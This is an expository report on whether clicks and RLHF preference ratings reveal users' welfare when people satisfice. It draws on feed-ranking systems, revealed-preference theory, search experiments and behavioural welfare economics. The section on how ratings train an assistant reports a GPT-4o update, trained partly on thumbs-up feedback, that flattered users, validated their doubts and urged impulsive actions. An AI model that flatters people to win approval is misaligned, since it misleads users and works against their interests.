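# Do engagement choices reveal welfare when users satisfice?

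## From a click to a claim about welfare

Engagement choices are the observable actions people take on digital services, such as clicking a post, watching a video, continuing a chat, pressing thumbs-up, or picking one of two answers. Companies log these choices and use them to train recommender systems, which select and rank the posts or videos each person sees. Companies also use them, along with other signals, to train AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

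Economists have long read people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Anyone who takes rising engagement as a sign that a product serves its users better makes the same inference. The inference works well enough if people choose the best option they have. But they may often satisfice instead, looking at options in some order and taking the first that is good enough. A satisficer's click shows that one option met her standard, and it may show nothing about the options after it.

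### How clicks train a feed

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages a click goes through at LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. Each time LinkedIn shows a member a post, it records an impression and labels it with what she did next: clicked, liked, commented, shared, or stayed on the post beyond a set time, which LinkedIn counts as a "long dwell". LinkedIn keeps the impressions that led to a click and a random tenth of those that did not.

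These labelled impressions train a ranking model. For each one, the model takes in the member's history (at most her latest 1,000 impressions from the training data, each with her response) and outputs a probability for every kind of action. If it gave a like probability p, its error is −log p if she liked the post and −log(1 − p) if she didn't. Training reduces the total error.

So far every post is a separate yes-or-no case, and nothing in the error sets one post against another. The comparison comes when the member next opens the app. The system gathers candidate posts, predicts her actions on each, and adds up the probabilities with weights:

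score = w₁ × P(long dwell) + w₂ × P(like, comment or share) + …

Suppose, with invented weights, that a long dwell counts 1 and a like, comment or share counts 10. A post with a 30% chance of a long dwell and a 1% chance of a reaction scores 0.40. A post with chances of 20% and 3% scores 0.50 and ranks higher. LinkedIn then applies some business rules to the ranked list. The company updates its ranking models daily with new interactions, so today's clicks affect what members see tomorrow.

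LinkedIn evaluated its new ranker with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users. Time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%. LinkedIn thus trained the model to predict engagement and also judged its success mainly by engagement. Neither figure measures whether members were glad of the extra time.

X describes the same core method for its For You feed. A model predicts the probabilities of engagement with each post, and a weighted combination of them gives the final score. The company published the ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that large platforms usually also include survey-based quality signals and scores from policy classifiers in the weighted sum, though behavioral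 data remain dominant. According to *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users steer in their own words, a platform produces the survey-based signals by asking some people whether an item was worth their time, then training a model to predict the answer at scale.

### How ratings train an assistant

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a language model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any answer. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps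 the assistant close to the fine-tuned model, because otherwise it drifts towards odd answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), then

P(a person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, adding five points to both changes nothing, and we can't tell from the picks whether both answers were excellent or both poor. The formula also has no term for how the person arrived at the pick, such as whether she read the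 second answer. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the same formula without a separate reward model.

Paid raters can supply the comparisons, but training can also draw on users' own reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Before release, the company ran a small A/B test and looked at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

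The update combined several changes, and the company's early assessment was only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It was also the company, not the users, that decided the update was bad for them. The episode does show that users' favorable choices can conflict with a developer's judgment of their interests, and that OpenAI first went with the choices.

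### Reading a ranking from choices

Both pipelines rest on revealed preference, the principle that an observer can learn what people prefer from what they choose, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces RLHF to this principle. Its review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. The review sampled papers that cite four works that helped establish training from human feedback, which probably skews the count. Still, the sampled papers are influential, and the practice is clearly common among them.

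Economists infer a ranking from a person's choices only if those choices are consistent. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the condition exactly. Write c(A) for what a person picks from a menu A. If A is part of a larger menu B, and her pick from B is also in A, then c(A) = c(B). For example, removing dishes she wasn't going to order must not change her order. Someone who picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b} violates this condition, which textbooks call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A person's choices satisfy it if and only if there is a single ranking from which she always picks the highest-ranked item on the menu.

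A person who always picks the top item in a fixed ranking obeys the rule. To show that, conversely, anyone who obeys the rule has such a ranking, say that x ranks above y if she picks x from the pair {x, y}. By the rule, whatever she picks from a large menu she also picks when paired with any other item on that menu, so her pick always ranks above the rest. The ranking also can't run in a circle. Suppose x ranks above y, and y above z. She can't pick y from {x, y, z}, because she picks x over y in a pair, and she can't pick z, because she picks y over z. She therefore picks x, so x ranks above z.

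The theorem assumes that the observer knows what a member would pick from every possible menu. A feed log records only what she picked from one sequence of posts, and rarely what she picked when the same posts appeared again with one missing.

Even a complete and consistent record of choices only summarizes behavior. Rubinstein and Salant separate the "behavioral preferences" that fit a person's choices from the "mental preferences" that reflect her well-being, and they see no reason to assume in advance that the two agree. In one of their examples, a man receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer concludes that he prefers A. If his files always come in alphabetical order, his choices will pass the consistency test, but the ranking they reveal will just be alphabetical order. In a more extreme example, a person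 reliably does whatever makes her least happy, so her choices fit a ranking that is the exact reverse of her mental preferences.

Some economists would reply that welfare analysis need not recover an objective behind the choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish two readings of standard welfare analysis. On one, choices are evidence of a person's true objectives. On the other, which they adopt, choice itself defines welfare. That spares the analyst much guesswork about people's minds. But the man chooses B if his pile is turned upside down, so an analyst who defers to his choices must decide how to handle two that conflict.

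### Choice, welfare and endorsement

A woman walks into a canteen at noon, sees lasagne at the first counter and takes it. The lasagne is her choice. A fish curry two counters further on would have been better for her, because she would have enjoyed it more and felt less heavy all afternoon. Her welfare preference, the ranking of dishes by how good they are for her, puts the curry above the lasagne, but nobody watching the till can see that. If she hears about the curry that evening, she may not mind. Lunch was short, the lasagne was fine, and she wants to choose lunch by taking the first decent dish she sees. She endorses that rule even though it did not get her the best dish. If she had gone in meaning to give up pasta, she might endorse neither the dish nor the rule.

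Endorsement is a person's approval of a choice, or of the rule that produced it, when she is informed and has thought about it. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) draw a related distinction between revealed preferences and "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They accept that the two coincide when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but not when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because surveys find that workers on average think such stock is less risky than a diversified fund. Lazar and colleagues use "considered preferences" for the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. That is close to endorsing an option, but it doesn't obviously cover the woman who knows about the curry and is still content with how she picks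 her lunch.

### Four premises

Now put the same woman in front of a feed. She clicks x, a clip of two celebrities quarrelling, while y, a report on plans to close her daughter's school, sits lower on the screen. Getting from "she clicked x when y was on offer" to "x is better for her than y" takes four premises:

1. She considered y.
2. She took the option she ranked highest.
3. The way the feed presented the options did not decide the matter.
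4. The ranking she acted on is one she would endorse.

If she considered the report and took her top-ranked option, then she acted on a ranking that put the clip above the report. If presentation did not decide her choice, she would also have chosen the clip on a differently arranged screen. If she would endorse the ranking, it did not come merely from being tired or misinformed. Moving from what she would endorse to what is good for her takes one more short step, which is to treat her informed judgment as the authority on her own welfare. A hedonist, who thinks welfare is a matter of how good life feels, would want further evidence.

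If a premise is false, the clip may still have been better for her that evening, but her click is no longer a reason to think so. The same holds for an assistant's reward model. Rawat argues that optimizing for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, which in practice means an explicit account of how the picks came about. The four premises are one demanding account of this kind.

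If the user satisfices, her click doesn't establish that she considered the report or that she chose the option she ranked highest. She may have stopped at the clip before reaching the report, and a logged impression proves only that the feed displayed the report. Even if she noticed both, she may have clicked the clip because it came first and was good enough.

Frames threaten the premise about presentation. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented or made that can change the choice without being part of what the person chooses. If the two items were swapped, she might click the report. Timing and circumstance can matter as much as layout. Hertel and colleagues found that when a member stays more than 15 seconds on the first post of a session, she is more likely to do so on later posts in that session. Similarity between the posts could explain some of this, but so could her having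 fifteen minutes free. The engineers treated the pattern as a training problem because the model could rely on labels it would not have when serving a live feed, so they shuffled the posts within each session in the training data.

Temptation can make the premise about endorsement false. The woman may have weighed both items and wanted the clip more, whatever the layout, and still wish she had read about the school. Mistaken beliefs can also make the premise false. The worker with all her savings in her employer's stock may have looked at every fund on the list and picked the one she ranked highest, but she might rank them differently with better information about the risk.

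## Satisficing and the evidence that people do it

The idea of satisficing goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can work out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex, and thought they often use simpler procedures. For example, a man selling his house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, he can take the first that reaches that price.

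Satisficing in this exact sense has three parts: an order in which the chooser examines the options, an aspiration level that divides them into good enough and not good enough, and a stopping rule, which is to take the first option that reaches that level.

She also needs a fallback in case nothing is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, define two. Under perfect recall she goes back and takes the best option she saw, and under no recall she takes the last one. In their example, a recruiter interviews everyone briefly and finds no satisfactory candidate. He can call them all back and hire the best, but if the earlier candidates are no longer available he may settle for the last person he met.

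Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when people find good options easily and fall when they don't. A seller who gets a run of poor offers would therefore lower his price, which makes it likely that he will eventually find an acceptable offer.

### Four posts

Suppose a user's welfare preference ranks four posts, from best to worst, c, a, b, d. Only c and a are good enough for her. The app lists posts alphabetically, and she reads from the top and opens one.

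If all four posts are available, she opens a, although c would have been better for her. If a is missing, she passes over b and opens c. If only b and d are available, neither is good enough, so she goes back to b if she has perfect recall and ends up with d if she has no recall. This report assumes from here on that she can scroll back and so has perfect recall. Her choices from every possible menu then look like those of someone who always picks the highest available post in the ranking a, c, b, d.

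Rubinstein and Salant show that this holds generally. If the order and the aspiration level stay fixed, a satisficer's choices fit a single ranking. The good-enough options rank highest, in the order she meets them. The other options rank below them, in their true welfare order if she has perfect recall and in reverse display order if she has none. Her choices therefore pass the consistency test for revealed preference, and an observer who trusts the test will conclude that a is better for her than c.

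### Other ways to miss the best post

People can miss c without satisficing, for example through limited search, where they choose the best of the options they look at. Suppose another user has the same welfare preference but never reads past the first two posts. From the full list, she reads a and b and opens a, as the satisficer does. But from a list of a and c, she reads both and opens c, whereas the satisficer would stop at a. Simon's model also allowed for people who consider only some of the available options, and *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) connects that assumption to separate research on "limited consideration".

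A third user might maximize with random error. She reads every post and picks the one that seems best, but her impression of each is a bit off. She will usually pick c, sometimes a, and only rarely d, and the order of the posts makes no difference.

| Procedure | Opens from a, b, c, d | Opens from a, c | Opens from b, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | c | c | b |
| Satisficing, perfect recall | a | a | b |
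| Satisficing, no recall | a | a | d |
| Limited search, first two posts | a | c | b |
| Maximizing with random error | usually c | usually c | usually b |

Optimal search with costs is harder to tell apart from satisficing, because the two can produce the same behavior. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a lecture for economics students, works through the standard model. A person knows how the values of unseen options are distributed, with density f(u), and pays a cost k to examine each one. If the best option so far is worth ū, one more look is worthwhile as long as

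k ≤ ∫ (u − ū) f(u) du, taken over all u above ū.

The right-hand side is the expected improvement from one more look. Suppose a post is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The chance that the next one is worth more than ū is (10 − ū)/10, and if it is, the average gain is (10 − ū)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (10 − ū)²/20. She should continue until she holds a post worth at least 8 if each look reduces her payoff by 0.2, or at least 6 if each look reduces it by 0.8.

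The cutoff stays the same however many posts remain. If her best post so far is below the cutoff, one more look is worthwhile whatever she does afterwards. If it is above the cutoff, one more look isn't worthwhile on its own, and she would stop after it anyway because her best post can only improve. An optimal searcher therefore takes the first option above a fixed level, as a satisficer does.

Unlike a satisficer, an optimal searcher derives her acceptance level from the effort of examining options and the distribution of their values. Simon's central argument was that people generally don't know these things. He worked out the best acceptance price for the house seller and noted that calculating it requires virtually complete information about the probabilities of future offers. The difference matters for welfare because an optimal searcher who misses c has, on average, saved effort worth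 more than what she missed, while a satisficer with a badly chosen standard may have lost out. Researchers can also test for the difference, because an optimal searcher's level should fall when options take more effort to examine and should not depend on how many there are.

### Why final choices are not enough

Dean explains in the same lecture why it is hard to test satisficing using only a record of final choices. If people always search in the same order, satisficing and maximizing both predict choices that fit a single ranking. If the order can change from one occasion to the next, satisficing fits any choices. Suppose the user opens d on Monday, b on Tuesday and a on Wednesday, each time from the full list. We could explain these choices, or any others, by assuming that all four posts are good enough for her and that each day she happened to look first at the one she opened.

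A feed log is somewhat better than this, since it records the order in which the app displayed the posts. But it doesn't record the order in which she read them or which ones she skipped.

### Choosing among sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided the problem by recording how people's choices changed while they were still deciding. They needed options whose true ranking they knew but which people would still get wrong, so they offered New York University students amounts of money written out as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each screen held 10, 20 or 40 sums, and each sum had three or seven operations. The average prize was about $4, and the students saw a graph of the distribution of prizes beforehand.

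In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and received the prizes they had picked in two rounds drawn at random. They missed the best prize in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the maximum. With 40 long sums on the screen, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up $7.12. Students made hardly any mistakes when the options were written in figures instead of words, so the mistakes depended on the effort of working out each option.

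A second version, with 76 students, produced what the researchers call choice-process data. Students could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid whatever the student had selected at that moment, which students learned only after the round. Someone who had found a $9 prize but left a $5 prize selected might have received only $5, so students had a reason to always keep the best prize they had found selected. The sequence of selections therefore records which prize each student thought was best at each point in the search.

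If people examine sums one by one and understand each before moving on, every switch should be to a larger prize. For nearly 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches were to a larger prize. To rule out luck, the researchers simulated 1,000 random choosers for each student, and 68 of the 76 students did better than 95% of their random choosers. When the researchers weighted switches to a smaller prize by the money lost, the number fell to 62, because a few of those switches lost a lot of money. The number of options on the screen had no effect on how often people switched to a larger prize, but it had a large effect on whether they found the best one.

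This suggests that an observer can learn more from a switch than from a final choice. A student who switches from one sum to another has looked at both, but her final choice alone shows only that she looked at the one she took.

Caplin and colleagues then used data from the version that paid for provisional choices to estimate the dollar value at which students stopped searching on each kind of screen. They call this value a reservation level, which is an aspiration level in dollars.

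| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best, standard version | Average loss, standard version | Missed the best, provisional choices paid | Estimated aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | 81% | $10.84 |

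The level rose with the number of options and fell when the sums were longer. (The paper's introduction states the effect of complexity backwards.) These were demanding standards, since fewer than one prize in ten was worth more than $9.54. A single fixed level for each kind of screen accounted for 82% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% to 81% when they were long. Stopping at random would have given 50%. The researchers had fitted the levels to these same decisions, so the percentages slightly overstate the rule's accuracy. A few students followed the rule very poorly.

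The students who found a large prize at once stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. So the students apparently weren't searching for a set time and then taking the best thing they had.

The results only partly fit optimal search. It predicts the lower standards for longer sums, because each look takes more effort, but not the higher standards on bigger screens. It also predicts that students would lower their standards during a round, because further effort became less likely to affect the payment as the seconds passed. To test this, the researchers compared options at which students stopped with options at which they kept going. They found that 24% of the relevant comparisons contradicted a fixed standard, while 32% contradicted a falling one. The students seem to have been using a rule of thumb of the kind Simon had in mind.

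The researchers also tested whether the students had looked at every prize but miscalculated. This pure-error model assumes that a student sees each prize's value plus a random error and takes whichever looks largest. The errors had to be implausibly large to fit the students' choices. On screens with 40 short sums, the range within one standard deviation of the true value was about $7 wide, when the average prize was only $4. Even with errors of that size, the model predicted too few failures. For 40 long sums in the provisional-choice version, it predicted that students would miss the best prize 44% of the time and lose $2.48, but they actually missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. People who made such large errors would also have switched to worse prizes much more often than these students did.

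Caplin and colleagues drew the errors from an extreme value distribution. With only two options, that model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers of reward models fit to people's picks between two answers. The formula therefore belongs to the family that failed here. However, the model failed on screens with at least ten options, and people comparing a pair may well look at both.

About 53% of the students in the provisional-choice version searched mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best prize was near the bottom. But display order didn't reliably show which sums they had examined. When the sums were long, even these students often held a prize smaller than one they should already have passed, which suggests that they were skipping some. In another experiment, which mixed sums of different lengths on one screen, many of the 21 students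 went for the short ones first. A feed user who skips long posts would be doing something similar.

Paying for provisional choices changed behavior somewhat. Averaged across the six kinds of screen, students missed the best prize 34% of the time in the standard version, 40% when the researchers added a two-minute limit, and 44% in the provisional-choice version. The weaker incentive to keep looking seems to have made people stop sooner. Still, students in the standard version also clicked on options before settling, and their clicks show the same upward switches and fixed stopping level.

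### Books, wine and other search records

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more mixed. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) discusses book purchases from a ComScore dataset that recorded the browsing of 152,000 users. A satisficer should buy from the last store she visits, unless she has visited them all, and she should be more likely to stop after seeing a good price. But some buyers went back to a store they had visited earlier, and the prices they had seen did not predict whether they kept looking. This behavior looks more like deciding in advance how many stores to check.

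Dean notes that these data have little statistical power. The analysts grouped all sellers into four "stores" and had to estimate the prices at stores where the person didn't buy. Buyers paid on average $2.60 more than the lowest available price and $1.99 more than the lowest price at the stores they had visited, so failing to look elsewhere was not the main reason they overpaid. Perhaps some of them preferred a familiar shop.

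Researchers can also design the task so that it records people's searches. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, asked 424 people in the UK to make hypothetical wine choices, clicking to reveal up to nine bottles one at a time. In almost 60% of choices, people took the last option they had revealed while others were still hidden, as satisficers would. However, in just over half of those cases, they had revealed no wine at all and had chosen to buy nothing. They may have been content without wine, or wanted to get through the survey. The remaining cases, a little over a quarter of all choices, are reasonable candidates for satisficing.

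*A Satisficing Choice Model*, a marketing study by Stüttgen and colleagues, is more favorable to satisficing. It combined records of what people looked at with their choices among products and found strong support for the satisficing stopping rule. Its model also predicted held-out choices better than a standard model of maximizing with random error. Sandorf and colleagues note that some people in that study kept looking after finding a satisfactory product, possibly to reassure themselves. They also mention an earlier analysis of survey choices by Sandorf and Campbell, in which only a minority satisficed but accounting for them changed the welfare estimates significantly.

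*When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) tested whether people satisfice when it makes sense to do so. Its 48 participants faced 100 problems, each with a hidden set of payoffs between 1 and 100. A participant could take the lowest payoff for free, pay a fee to receive the highest, or pay a different fee to name an aspiration level and learn whether any payoff reached it. She could then try again with another level or settle for the lowest payoff in the range she had narrowed down. A theory by the economist Charles Manski describes the best choices for someone who wants to keep her largest possible regret small. It recommends satisficing only at certain combinations of fees, with each level set halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. The participants' behavior fitted the theory's account of how to satisfice better than its account of when to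 do so.

### When the first options are poor

The user with four posts keeps the same aspiration level throughout her search. Newer work on choice overload, the tendency to stick with a default more often when there are more alternatives, suggests that people sometimes lower theirs as they search. *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants could keep a default worth 6 points or uncover other options, again written as sums, one at a time in an order the researchers controlled. In the main treatment, with 307 participants, the other options in a set all came from either a good or a bad distribution, and participants did not know which. When a set contained something better than the default, people still kept the default 9% of the time if there was one alternative, and 38% to 44% of the time if there were 10, 15 or 20.

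A satisficer with a fixed level can't behave like this. If she gives up the default in a small set for something better, the default must have been below her level, or she would never have started looking. It is still below her level in a larger set, so she will look there too until she finds something better.

De Lara and Dean consider three kinds of search that can produce the pattern. A person might get tired, so that her level falls with each look. She might lower her level after seeing a few bad options because she infers that the whole set is bad. Or she might decide beforehand how many options to examine and reach that number before finding a good one. In the data, people were more likely to stop the more options they had examined, the better the best option they had seen, and the worse the set seemed overall. If people had fixed the number of looks in advance, the values they saw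 would not have affected when they stopped, so De Lara and Dean rule that out and conclude that both fatigue and learning play a part. The overload was smaller in a second group, who were told that all values came from one known distribution.

About half of the increase in default choices came from people who started looking but stopped before uncovering a better option. Most of the rest came from people who had uncovered a better option but kept the default, either because they miscalculated or hadn't really read the better option. Only about an eighth came from people who never started looking.

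The user with four posts could do the same. Suppose the app lists them as d, b, c, a. If her standard is fixed, she skips d and b and chooses c, the best of the four. If two dull posts lower her standard, she may choose b and never see c.

### From sums to feeds

The 38% failure rate shows that people who want the best option, and would earn real money by choosing it, still stop early when options take effort to judge. It is not an estimate of how often feed users miss what is best for them. The experimenters could count mistakes because $12 is better than $9 for everyone, but nobody has such a scale for posts.

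Several features of a feed probably make the problem smaller. Glancing at a headline takes less effort than adding up eight numbers, and students choosing among ten short sums missed the best prize only 7% of the time. A ranking system is also designed to put attractive posts near the top, whereas a sum's value was unrelated to its position on the screen. Most importantly, a click on a feed rarely ends the search. Someone who opens post a can close it and scroll on to c, so satisficing better describes choices that exclude one another, such as which film to watch tonight.

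Other features of feeds make the problem worse. A feed has far more than 40 items and often no end. Its users aren't shown a graph of how good the posts are, so they have to infer this from the posts they see. De Lara and Dean found the most early stopping in this situation. A headline is also a poor guide to whether an article is worth reading, so judging a post may take several minutes.

A rater comparing two answers from an AI assistant is satisficing if they read the first, find it good enough and pick it without reading the second. There are only two options, but judging a long answer properly can be harder than doing a sum. The closest figure in these experiments comes from de Lara and Dean's smallest sets, which offered a plain number and a sum worth more. People kept the smaller prize 9% of the time, but there were only 53 such cases and none involved reading a long text.

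## Reading welfare from choices made under different conditions

If an app reorders its list, a satisficer may open a different post, and her two choices then conflict as evidence of her welfare. Bernheim and Rangel designed their framework for conflicts like this. It lets an analyst draw conclusions where a person's choices agree and leave the rest open, without having to explain why some choices conflict.

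### Options and conditions

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is a frame, which they call an ancillary condition. A frame might be the order of a list or the time at which a person chooses.

An analyst has to decide which conditions of a choice to include in the description of the options. Including all of them would remove every conflict between choices. "Post a at the top of the screen" and "post a at the bottom" would be different options, so a user who opens one and ignores the other would be consistent. But each option would then occur in only one situation, and her choice there would give no guidance about any other.

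They suggest testing a feature by imagining that someone else makes the decision for her. Features that belong only to the experience stay the same, while features of the act of choosing change. If a planner must give her a red car or a green one, the colors are the same as if she were choosing, so he can sensibly ask which she would choose. Now suppose a friend picks a post from the app and sends it to her. The post is as long and as funny as before, but its position in the list was a condition of the friend's choice and not of hers, so position is an ancillary condition.

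Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, uses the same test to classify hunger at the time of choosing, but not hunger at the time of eating, as an ancillary condition. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment that separated the two. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the experimenters varied the delivery time separately. For any given delivery time, people who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Their hunger when choosing had changed the choice, though it did not affect how hungry they would be when the snack arrived.

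For some features, it is hard to tell whether they affect only a user's choices or also her welfare. The number of likes under a post may affect whether she opens it, but it may also affect how much she enjoys it, if she likes reading what everyone else is reading. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify such features differently. Their method works with any of these classifications, and if two analysts reach different conclusions, they can at least see where their classifications differ.

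### The unambiguous choice relation

The framework's central tool is the unambiguous choice relation, P*. It ranks x above y if the person never chooses y in any situation that counts and offers both. She needn't always choose x, since she may like a third option better. If she chooses each of x and y at least once in such situations, P* leaves them unranked.

The framework assumes that every finite set of options occurs in at least one situation that counts, and that the person chooses something in each situation. Under these assumptions, P* cannot contain a cycle, however erratic her choices are. The proof resembles the one for ordinary revealed preference. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, she could choose none of them from {x, y, z}, because each would have another ranked above it. That contradicts the second assumption. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.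 A cycle would leave an analyst with nothing to recommend, because every option in it would be worse than some other one.

Without the assumption that every set occurs, P* can be cyclic. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. If only these pairs count, P* ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. If the set of all three also counts and she picks x from it, P* no longer ranks z above x, because she has chosen x with z available. It still ranks x above y and y above z, but it leaves x and z unranked.

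The reason to use P* over other criteria is that it is the most discerning one that never overrules a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person picked. P* never does this, because if she picked y with x available, it doesn't rank x above y. Any criterion that makes a comparison P* doesn't make will overrule a choice somewhere. If it ranks x above y and P* does not, then by the definition of P* she chose y with x available in some situation that counts, and the criterion overrules that choice.

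P* can also leave open whether the best option on a menu is one a person never picks from it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a man who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for him, since he chose it, or strawberry may be best and the thirty jars overwhelmed him. His choices alone can't show which is true, and P* ranks neither option above the other.

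### Back to the four posts

The user from the previous section, whose welfare preference ranks the four posts c, a, b, d, finds only c and a good enough. Her choices in two display orders are:

| Available posts | Alphabetical order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | a | c |
| a, b | a | a |
| b, c | c | c |
| b, d | b | b |
| a, b, c, d | a | c |

If only alphabetical lists count, she never opens c when a is available, so P* ranks a above c, which reverses their true order. The rest of the ranking is right, with c above b and b above d. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* coincides with ordinary revealed preference whenever choices pass the standard consistency test. Her choices pass it here, so both rankings contain the same error.

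They could fairly reply that this analyst has included too few situations. Their framework covers every situation a theory of behavior applies to, including ones nobody has logged, and a good theory would predict that reversing the list changes her choice. But the alphabetical log gives the analyst no reason to adopt that theory, because a user who likes option a best would have produced the same log.

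If we count choices from lists in every order, P* leaves a and c unranked, because she sometimes opens each when the other is available. It still ranks both above b, and b above d. It makes five of the six possible comparisons, and all five are now correct.

More generally, if a satisficer's standard is fixed and every order counts, the unranked pairs are those in which both posts are good enough. In a feed of 40 posts with ten good-enough ones, that is 45 pairs out of 780. These pairs are few, but they are all among the ten best posts, where a company deciding what to show first most needs guidance. If c moved to the top of the list, the user would open c instead of a, but this isn't an improvement by the standard of P* because P* doesn't rank c above a.

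How much satisficing limits what choices reveal about welfare depends on how good a post must be for the user to open it. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when the first is available. They prove that as a person's choices approach those of a perfect maximizer, P* approaches the maximizer's ranking. Their example is a satisficer whose choices leave less and less room for improvement. If a user opens only excellent posts, the posts P* leaves unranked are all excellent, and she loses little by missing the best one. If she opens anything mildly diverting, P* leaves most of her feed unranked.

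### Deleting suspect choices

An analyst who wants more comparisons from P* can exclude some situations. The situations that remain are the welfare-relevant domain. Excluding situations never removes a comparison from P* and may add some, because it leaves fewer cases in which the person chose y when x was available.

Bernheim and Rangel's main proposed rule is to exclude choices a person makes while misperceiving her options. She may have noticed only some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted what an option would lead to. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. His choice doesn't show that he is indifferent to being run over, so the analyst excludes it and uses the choices he makes when he notices the traffic. Evidence that a choice is suspect can come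 from psychology or neuroscience, from a simple test of what the person knew, or from her own statement that she overlooked something.

The rule fails for the user who never saw c, although it seems made for her. This follows from the framework's definitions. Whenever a and c are both available, she stops at the first one she meets and doesn't see the other, so every situation that offers both is one in which a good-enough post went unseen. If the analyst deletes all of these situations, the set {a, c} never occurs in those that remain, which breaks the assumption that every finite set of options does.

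P* then stops working as a ranking. No remaining situation offers both a and c, so she never chooses c when a is available, and P* ranks a above c. For the same reason, it also ranks c above a. The analyst could fix this by requiring at least one actual choice to support each comparison, which would leave a and c unranked, as they were before the deletions.

The deduction assumes that a and c are both always good enough for her. On a day when only c was good enough, she would read a, move on and open c, and that choice would survive.

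Bernheim and Rangel also mention a more ambitious alternative to deletion. If the analyst knew which options the person thought she had, he could treat her choice as a choice from that smaller set. This doesn't help either, because when she opened *a* she had read either *a* alone or *a* with *b* or *d*, and none of those sets includes *c*. Opening *a* also isn't a mistake by their definition, which requires a contradictory choice in a situation that isn't suspect, and she has made no such choice.

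The analyst might instead argue that the user didn't misperceive anything, because she knew that more posts followed and decided not to look. On that view, all her choices count, and a and c are again unranked.

Bernheim briefly considers a person with well-behaved preferences who sometimes satisfices when she has more than two options. If we know this about her, he writes, we should count only her choices from pairs. This works if she compares both members of each pair. The user with four posts doesn't, since she opens a from a list of a and c without reading c. Neither does a rater who picks the first AI answer without reading the second. Counting only pairs also violates the assumption that every set occurs, though if a person compares each pair using a single ranking, her choices won't form a circle.

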